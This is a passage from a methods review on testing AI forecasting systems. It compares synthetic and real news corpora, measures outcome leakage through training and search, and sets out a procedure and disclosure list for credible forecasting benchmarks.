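Invented events stop being unknown to a model once it trains on articles about them. In one ParallelEvents experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on only about 90 generated articles covering 15 invented disasters, going through the articles ten times, and the model then answered 80.3% of single-fact questions correctly. The effect would probably be weaker if a web crawl picked up a published corpus, since the articles would be a tiny part of the training data. Glockner and colleagues encrypted their dataset to keep it out of such crawls.

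A future date also protects an invented fact only until the real outcome is known. After the 2034 World Cup, newer models will have learned the real winner in training, and an invented result will contradict that knowledge much as moving the United Kingdom to Oceania does now. Such contradictions can lower accuracy. After Llama 3.1 8B had taken in altered versions of very well-known facts, it answered only 17.86% of related questions correctly. A model tested in 2035 could therefore score lower than one tested in 2026 even if it is better at reading comprehension.

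Zheng and colleagues can refresh the dataset by moving its dates forward or shuffling details such as locations and winners. This works well for a hurricane, which could as easily happen in 2043 as in 2030, but less well for a World Cup with real players, who would be 13 years older, or for an event whose host is already fixed. Events with only invented people and places, as in NeoQA, do not have this problem because they will never have a real outcome.

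### Choosing the facts before writing the text

In NeoQA, one model both invents the events and writes the news. Amalvy and Huang (2026) separated these tasks in *Beyond Known Facts*. They extracted 1.6 million dated facts, such as who joined which team or won which award, from YAGO 4.5, a database drawn largely from Wikidata. A program called TLogic learned rules from sequences of these facts. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of past cases meeting its conditions in which its prediction came true.

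For each day of 2026, the method picked a type of fact, had TLogic complete it for up to four people or organisations, and kept the valid result with the highest confidence. This produced 4,209 forecast facts. Llama 3.3 70B then turned the facts into short newspaper-style texts, at a total cost of $9.88. Amalvy and Huang avoided forecasting programs based on language models because they did not want those models' biases in the test.

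This control stops the text generator from choosing what happens, but an article can still report events that happen after its own date. One published example is dated Friday 2 January 2026 and reports, in the past tense, four changes of sports team between 6 and 10 January. This is harmless when the task is to extract facts from the text. In a forecasting test, the article would reveal outcomes up to eight days early, even though no model could have memorised them.

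Amalvy and Huang compared the forecast facts with real facts from 2022, using Llama to turn both into text in the same way. Mistral 7B, a small model, had to extract each fact with its date, either alone or as part of a larger extraction system called EDC. They also swapped the years to test whether an unfamiliar date alone would lower performance. The table gives strict F1 scores for texts containing one fact each. F1 combines the share of facts a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

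| Facts | Year in the text | EDC | Mistral 7B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from 2022 | 2022 | 72.90 | 67.87 |
| Real, from 2022 | 2026 | 72.16 | 65.85 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 2022 | 70.45 | 64.72 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 2026 | 70.08 | 61.88 |

The overall gap is 2.8 points for EDC and 6.0 for Mistral alone. When the year is the same, it shrinks to 2.1–2.5 points for EDC and 3.1–4.0 for Mistral. On texts with several facts, EDC scored 85.29 on the real facts and 84.30 on the forecast ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

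Amalvy and Huang attribute the remaining gap to the model's familiarity with the real facts. The gap may instead arise because forecast facts are odder. A rule can send a footballer to a club that would never sign them, and such a sentence may be harder for a model to process. Real facts from 2024 and 2025 would help to settle this, because they are plausible but postdate the December 2023 release of this version of Mistral. Either way, the gap is only a few points when the answer is in the text.

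*UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) also uses synthetic facts, with questions about the order and timing of events. Five models did well on the simpler questions but performed worse overall than on questions about real facts. Some of that difference may be because the models couldn't rely on memory. The synthetic questions may also be harder, since the models had particular trouble with events that overlap or depend on something much earlier in the sequence. Researchers can generate new scenarios for each test, so publishing the old ones does little damage.

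### Why invented news cannot test real forecasting

In a forecasting test set in an invented world, what happens next depends on the generator, its prompt and any random draw. NeoQA prompts its generator for small, local developments, a balance of good and bad news, and at most one high-impact proposal. The script then picks among the proposals at random, so an unusual development may be as likely as an ordinary one. These choices are sensible for a reading test, but they also determine how often scandals, closures and recoveries happen in the invented world.

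A forecaster does best by matching those frequencies. If an event happens with probability q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of restaurants close within a month of a scandal like the one in Alveris, but 40% do in the generator's stories. One system always forecasts 40% and another always 10%.

| | Expected score in the invented world | Expected score in the real world |
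|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Forecast of 10% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The first system does better on invented events but worse on real ones. This ranking is wrong even though no outcome has leaked, and a larger corpus would only make it more certain. A system built on a model similar to the generator is the most likely to have an unfair advantage, because both models may have learned similar patterns in how stories develop. GPT-4 Turbo's score without the articles suggests that this can happen. If a program such as TLogic chooses the facts instead, a system that learned the same rules would have an unfair advantage, because it could predict the invented events unusually easily.

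The same applies to trading. In the generated news, shares may always recover after a cyberattack because the generator tends to write happy endings. If an agent profits by learning this pattern, that helps confirm that the software works, but it would not show how real shares behave.

Invented worlds allow a test for leaks that real history does not. ParallelEvents has two versions of its British election, one close and one a landslide. If a generator writes the pre-election news separately for each version, with the result in its prompt, a reader that sees only this news should give similar forecasts for both, apart from random variation. If the forecasts consistently lean towards the result in each version, the generator has revealed the result too early.

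The random draws in NeoQA could serve the same purpose. A researcher who kept all three versions of each next event could show them to a forecaster along with the earlier articles. If the script chooses each version with equal probability, the best possible forecast is one in three for each, which gives a Brier score of 0.222. The 15 timelines contain 135 such draws. A score clearly below 0.222 across them would show that the earlier articles contain a clue to the choice, which they should not.

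## Development on synthetic news, final results on real news

A score on synthetic news is most useful if it predicts how a system will do on real news. Nobody appears to have tested this for forecasting, so the best evidence comes from model-written tests of translation, mathematics and reading. These tests can rank models in much the same order as human-written ones, but they tend to favour the model that wrote them. Real news doesn't have that problem, but searching it carelessly also leaks outcomes.

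### How much a model gains on its own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote a text also graded its translations. Each model gave its own translations the best average rank, between 1.12 and 1.22, and gave those of the other two models average ranks between 1.46 and 1.78.

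To separate this preference from real ability, they define

self-bias = rank on the model's own test − average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means the model does better on its own test. The table gives the average over the four languages, with two kinds of grader.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test, a separate program grades it | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
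| Model writes and grades the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the test therefore accounts for 81% of GPT-4.1's self-bias but only 17% of Claude's. When researchers score forecasts against real outcomes, no model does the grading, so the first row is the better guide. A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 places among three models is small, but it could determine which of two similar systems ranks higher.

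Texts by the same model were more alike than texts by different models, even when the topics differed. The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply a translation at the same time. For Gemini's Bemba texts, this lowered the translation error score from 8.49 to 2.73. A generator that writes a news article together with its test question might likewise make the question too easy.

English news would probably show less self-bias. The languages in this study have little text online, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive. In widely used languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, which made any bias hard to measure. Xu and colleagues also found self-bias on open-ended chat requests, so the problem is not limited to translation. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias by an amount that varied between models.

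*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured self-bias in scores instead of ranks. It divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio on a test the model had written and on a human-written one. Across seven models, the ratio averaged 0.103 higher on the model's own test in mathematics and 0.058 higher in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, those gains equal about 6.2 and 3.5 percentage points.

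Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for most of the self-bias, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and then gets credit for it. The choice of topics accounted for 18% and 11%, and the style of writing for 15% and 9%. A forecasting test that uses real outcomes as its answers avoids the bias from wrong answers, but that bias returns when the generator invents the events and also writes the answers.

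*SILENCER* addresses this problem with several generators that pool their topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. It then gives more weight to tests that agree with the combined result. The method raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

Using several generators would not remove leakage, however. Models from three developers may have different styles, but if they were all trained on text from 2021, they all contain information about the pandemic. Combining their articles averages out the differences between the models but not the information they share.

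### Whether model-written tests keep the right order

Giving the generator real documents to work from can produce a test that ranks models much as human-written questions do. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions, had language models write new questions from the same passages, and tested a range of models on both sets. With questions from several generators mixed together, the correlation between the two sets was 0.91 for model rankings and 0.74 for accuracy.

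The ranking of the models therefore carried over better than their scores. A correlation of 0.74 means that accuracy on the generated questions explains only about 55% of the variation in accuracy on the human-written ones. The rank correlation may also overstate how well the generated questions would rank similar systems, because the tested models differed widely in size. A rough test can separate a weak model from a strong one, but two versions of the same forecasting agent are much harder to tell apart.

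Model-written questions can also hide signs of what a tested model has trained on. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. The accuracy of eight tested models rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points after their training cutoffs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8), though it should have dropped if they had benefited from training on the earlier papers.

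Fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of such papers did show a drop, of 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on the study's own papers and 3.5 to 5.3 points for three others on papers from an earlier benchmark. One explanation is that rewriting keeps a model from recognising what it has read. Another is that remembering a paper is little help with a question that takes more than five steps of reasoning. A test on programming problems favours the first explanation, because the usual drop disappeared when a model reworded the problems and left their solutions unchanged.

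For a news corpus, then, equal scores before and after a cutoff are weak evidence that nothing leaked. The corpus probe described earlier reduces the risk of missing a leak by also querying the generator directly for the outcomes. These queries should be short and use the wording of the original reports.

### Later information in date-filtered search

A researcher who switches to real news usually starts with a search engine that can filter results by date. El Lahib and colleagues tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the date each question opened as the cutoff. They fetched about 100 pages per question through Google, then repeated the search on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model graded every page for information from after the cutoff.

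| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Gives at least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Gives strong later information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| States the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The grader matched human labels exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The figures should therefore be roughly right, but they cover all the pages found, and a forecasting system would read only some of them. The forecasting test used 93 questions for which Google returned an answer page, with an average of 2.6 such pages per question. A system that read ten of the 100 pages at random would see an answer page in at most about a quarter of cases. The risk is higher if the search engine ranks these pages near the top.

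Older questions leaked more because publishers had more time to update the pages. On Google, 46% of pages for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

The leaks took several forms. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no leak in its own text, but a link beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

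Search rankings can also leak information about later events, even when every page has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high. The ranking probably reflects what people came to care about after the pandemic began, much as a generator may choose stories that later became important. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking by simple word matching or with an older embedding model, although either may find fewer useful articles.

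Checking the content of each result removes most of the obvious leaks. *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, used such a filter and then audited 10,000 of the results it had kept. A model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating something that happened after the date limit. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks among 1,000 results that the model had passed. The model could still have missed up to about 30 leaks in the 10,000 results, which would raise the rate to about 1.7%.

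Even a 1.37% leak rate matters when a system reads many results. If the leaks were spread evenly and a system read 50 results for each forecast, about half of its forecasts would include at least one leak.

Published collections of evidence have the same problem. AVeriTeC, a widely used set of fact-checked claims, includes web evidence for each one. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found a reliable date on the page for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 18.8% of those dated pieces were from after the claim. The rate for the other 60% is unknown.

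### New claims that old knowledge can settle

If a test uses only claims from after a model's cutoff, the model can't have read the fact-checks, but it may still know the answers. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compiled ClaimReview2025Q4, a set of 901 claims that fact-checkers had covered between October and December 2025. Six models each wrote a fact-checking article about every claim without searching, and the researchers measured how closely the evidence in each article matched the evidence in the human fact-check.

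Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims passed the threshold on all three similarity measures. A case study of four such claims suggests why. One said that an English town had cancelled its New Year fireworks so a walrus could sleep, which happened in 2022. Another said that Barron Trump had announced a Senate run for 2028. A model can reject that claim if it knows he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

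GPT-4o-mini, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, had 23% of the claims flagged, compared with 17% for GPT-5.2, whose stated cutoff is August 2025. Training on later text is therefore not needed to explain these results. Most of the flagged claims are probably not parametric leakage as defined here, because the facts were public before the as-of date. A forecaster may use such facts, but they spoil a test of whether a system can find and read evidence.

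With web search, all six models did better on the flagged claims than on the other claims. Accuracy was 5.0 to 10.9 points higher, and Macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts, was 2.2 to 11.3 points higher. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best Macro-F1 on flagged claims and GPT-5.2 had the best on the rest. This is weak evidence of a change in ranking, because each model had its own set of flagged claims. Flagged claims may also be easier for reasons other than memory.

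General knowledge also helps a model judge made-up claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) checked whether GPT-4o-mini could judge 800 AI-written false claims about events after its cutoff. It found no basis for a judgement in 398 cases, general knowledge as the basis in 370, and recall of a specific fact in one. The share with no basis fell to 17% for claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because the Forum was already the subject of conspiracy theories. These results are another reason to use the no-article baseline recommended earlier.

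Tests also go out of date as developers release new models. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) required all evidence to be older than the claim, but only 22 of its test claims dated from after Gemini 2.5 Pro's January 2025 knowledge cutoff. *VeriTaS* (2026) adds new claims every quarter and found that models had higher error rates on claims from after their cutoffs.

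### Frozen archives

Publishers cannot update the pages in a frozen archive, but its safety also depends on how the articles are dated. The safest date to use is when a crawler fetched the page, although this causes a delay. If an article from 1 March was fetched on 5 March, the forecaster gets it four days late.

*Forecast-Dojo* built its archive of 18.8 million articles from Common Crawl News. It dated 58.6% of them by the publisher's stated publication date, 28.3% by the stated modification date, and only 13.1% by fetch time. If a publisher changed a page without changing the stated dates, the article could contain facts from after its assigned date. *Forecast-Dojo* also used a language model to check the articles retrieved for each question for leaked outcomes, and dropped any question with a suspected leak.

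News search improved the forecasts of all 12 models, but none did as well as the prediction market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 on a version of the Brier score that adds the errors for all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. This gives some reassurance that the archive did not often reveal the answers, because frequent leaks would probably have let the best models beat the market.

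Memory of the outcomes is a separate risk. The test questions opened on or after 1 March 2026, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has a stated cutoff of 16 February, so the margin is two weeks rather than the months suggested earlier. Paleka and colleagues describe a GPT-4o version with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting held that month, although it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. Even a model's release date is not a firm limit on the news available to it if the developer later adds news to the system prompt.

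An archive like this is also expensive to use. GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast when it started its research from scratch each time. The full test has 3,188 forecasts per model, so one run would cost about $18,650. The filters for long-running, active and well-covered questions left only 230 of 13,920 candidate events, so the results may not carry over to obscure questions.

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each has an exact creation time, and the database returns only those created before the as-of date. This prevents most retrieval leakage but doesn't affect what a model remembers from training, so the study used nine models that were older than the test period.

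The selection of posts and questions still used some hindsight. The archive kept only posts with a score of at least 5, which may favour posts that turned out to be right because people can vote after the as-of date. A language model was also given each outcome and measured how well the archive supported it, and the researchers kept only 216 markets with strong evidence. Search may therefore look more useful than it would on a random set of questions.

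Search improved the Brier score for eight of the nine models, but it made answers about entertainment worse. Most of those questions asked whether a song would reach number one, and the answer was usually no. The models tended to answer no without search, but changed their answers when search returned enthusiastic comments from fans. Generated news may lack this kind of misplaced enthusiasm, and it may also lack coverage of mergers that never took place.

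### News by the minute and live questions

A trading test can need the time a headline was published as well as the date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when the test matched headlines to that day's closing price. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the test used each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening price. Much of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed.

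Generated articles usually have a date but no time. A trading test should therefore release each article only after that day's close and let the system trade at the next opening.

The benchmark also checks its own software for leaks. It replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the agent's recorded decisions. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay the same. When the chosen days were days on which the agent traded, the check found all 48 leaks the researcher had planted. When other days were chosen, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. The check cannot detect what a model remembers from training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked about share-price moves in 2022 without being given any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff.

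Results also vary with the random seed. Two runs of the same model that differed only in seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A single run of each system would often rank the systems in the wrong order, whether the news was synthetic or real.

Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench use questions about events that have not happened yet and score the forecasts later. The outcomes therefore cannot be in a model's training data or on any web page when the forecasts are made. However, the answers may take months or years to arrive, and, as *Forecast-Dojo* points out, researchers cannot recreate the same conditions for a model released later.

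A live test can still mislead. A system may match a prediction market by copying its odds, which shows little skill. It may also score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses the winner of a presidential election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. It would do extremely well half the time. A test with 200 political questions may therefore contain far fewer than 200 independent results.

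| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date-filtered search | Articles the search engine recognises as too recent | Updated pages, wrong dates, hindsight in rankings | Checking every result |
| Frozen archive dated by fetch time | Updates after the as-of date | Memory of outcomes, hindsight in selection and ranking | Storage, delayed articles, gaps in coverage |
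| Trading test by publication minute | Trading on news before it appears | Memory of prices, luck | Precise timestamps, many runs |
| Live questions | Any knowledge of the outcome | Copied odds, linked questions | Months of waiting, no reruns |

### A procedure for using both kinds of news

These findings suggest using synthetic news during development and real news for published results. The evidence a team needs depends on how it plans to use the score.

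Synthetic news is enough to find software faults during development. A team can check whether an agent reads dates correctly, notices contradictory reports or can handle 1,000 articles on one subject. The team can also run stress tests on events that have never happened. The articles can contain leakage in all these tests, because the correct behaviour does not depend on a real outcome.

An ablation, which removes or changes one part of a system to measure its effect, needs more care, and the team should ask beforehand whether leaked outcomes could produce the same result. In the trading study, a prompt instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced one agent's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the reduction appeared in all six pairs of runs. Knowledge of later prices is unlikely to explain such a consistent change. Leakage is a more plausible explanation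 when giving an agent more articles improves its Brier score, because the extra articles may also contain more leaked hints.

Swapping the articles between questions also helps show whether an agent uses their content. When the same study gave agents another company's headlines, their returns changed by −2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 1.1. Those agents gained little, if anything, from the company-specific content of the headlines. If a swap on synthetic news lowers the score, the agent is using the content, although that content may be a leak.

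To choose between two systems, the team should take these steps:

1. Run the corpus probe and report the largest leak that the data still allow.
2. Use at least three generators from different developers, preferably none of them related to the models inside the systems.
3. Run each system several times and score it separately on each generator's articles.
4. Repeat the comparison with real articles from a frozen archive, using the same questions and dates.
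5. Choose the winner only if it also leads on the real articles by more than chance would explain.

The comparison with real articles matters most, because the generators may all know the same outcomes. Both systems should use models released before the outcomes, or reader leakage could affect every score. If the synthetic and real results disagree, the team should rely on the real results and look for the cause in the generated articles.

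A public claim of forecasting skill must be based on outcomes that occurred after the effective training cutoff of every model involved. These include the generator, the forecaster, the model that ranks search results, and any model that filters or summarises the articles. When a model's cutoff is uncertain, its release date is the safer limit.

*BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests agents on biomedical studies, applies such a rule to a group of models. The models' stated cutoffs ran from September 2025 to June 2026, and every task came from a paper that first appeared after June 2026. The benchmark's creators searched for the earliest version of each paper and excluded 95 candidates because a preprint had appeared earlier. A forecasting test would also need a margin for uncertain cutoffs.

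The questions need the same care as the articles. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set that a model had written from later news. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. For a public claim, people or models should write the questions before the outcomes are known.

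### What to disclose

A reader can judge the result only if the team publishes enough detail about both kinds of news:

- the exact version, role, stated cutoff and release date of every model, with the results of any cutoff tests
- the generator's prompts, its source documents, and the number of articles discarded and why
- where the right answers came from, and whether the person or model choosing the questions knew them
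- how the real articles got their dates, with the share dated by each method
- the score of each system without articles
- the result of the leakage probe with its 95% interval
- separate scores for real news and for each generator, never only a combined average
- the number of runs, and which questions depend on the same event
- every decision that the team based on the final test questions

Several studies already publish parts of this list. *BioStudyBench* gives each model's stated cutoff, and *Forecast-Dojo* gives the share of articles dated by each method. Publishing these details lets others see which leaks remain possible, though it does not remove them.

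### An example with a forecasting agent

Suppose a team is building an agent that forecasts company events such as mergers and dividend cuts. The team wants to know whether the agent should read 30 articles per question instead of five. The figures in this example are invented.

The team begins with generated news about fictional companies. They find that the agent often confuses an article's date with the date of the event it describes, and they fix this. They base no claims about forecasting on this step.

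Next, the team collects 450 questions that opened and resolved between September and December 2025, all about real companies. The forecasting model came out in May 2025, so its training data cannot include the outcomes. Three newer generators with 2026 training cutoffs write articles for the same dates. The team also takes real articles from a frozen archive that dates each article by when it was fetched.

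| Source of the articles | Brier score with 5 articles | Brier score with 30 articles | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 0.190 | 0.165 | 0.025 |
| Generator 2 | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.023 |
| Generator 3 | 0.188 | 0.170 | 0.018 |
| Real archive | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.003 |

Based on the generated articles alone, the team would choose 30 articles with some confidence, because the results agree across all three generators. The real archive does not support that choice. Assuming the improvement has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, its 95% interval on real news is about −0.011 to 0.017. The average improvement on generated news, 0.022, is above that range. One likely reason is that 30 generated articles contain more hints about the outcomes than five do. Since reading 30 real articles costs more and has no clear benefit, the team keeps five.

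The team then replaces the forecasting model with a newer one, released on 31 July 2026, and wants to claim that news improves the agent's forecasts. No other part of the system is newer. The team uses only questions that opened after 31 July and compares the agent's forecasts with and without real articles.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02, with the same standard deviation as before, the team needs

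n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² = 441 questions

By early December, only 260 suitable questions have resolved. The team freezes the system, adds 181 questions that are still open, and waits for all of them to resolve before scoring any. Scoring the first 260 at once and stopping if the result looked good would make a false success more likely.

Suppose the final scores are 0.199 with articles and 0.220 without. The improvement is 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.035 if the questions are independent. The team can then claim that real news improved this agent's forecasts on company events from that period. It publishes the results from the generated articles separately, as part of the development record.
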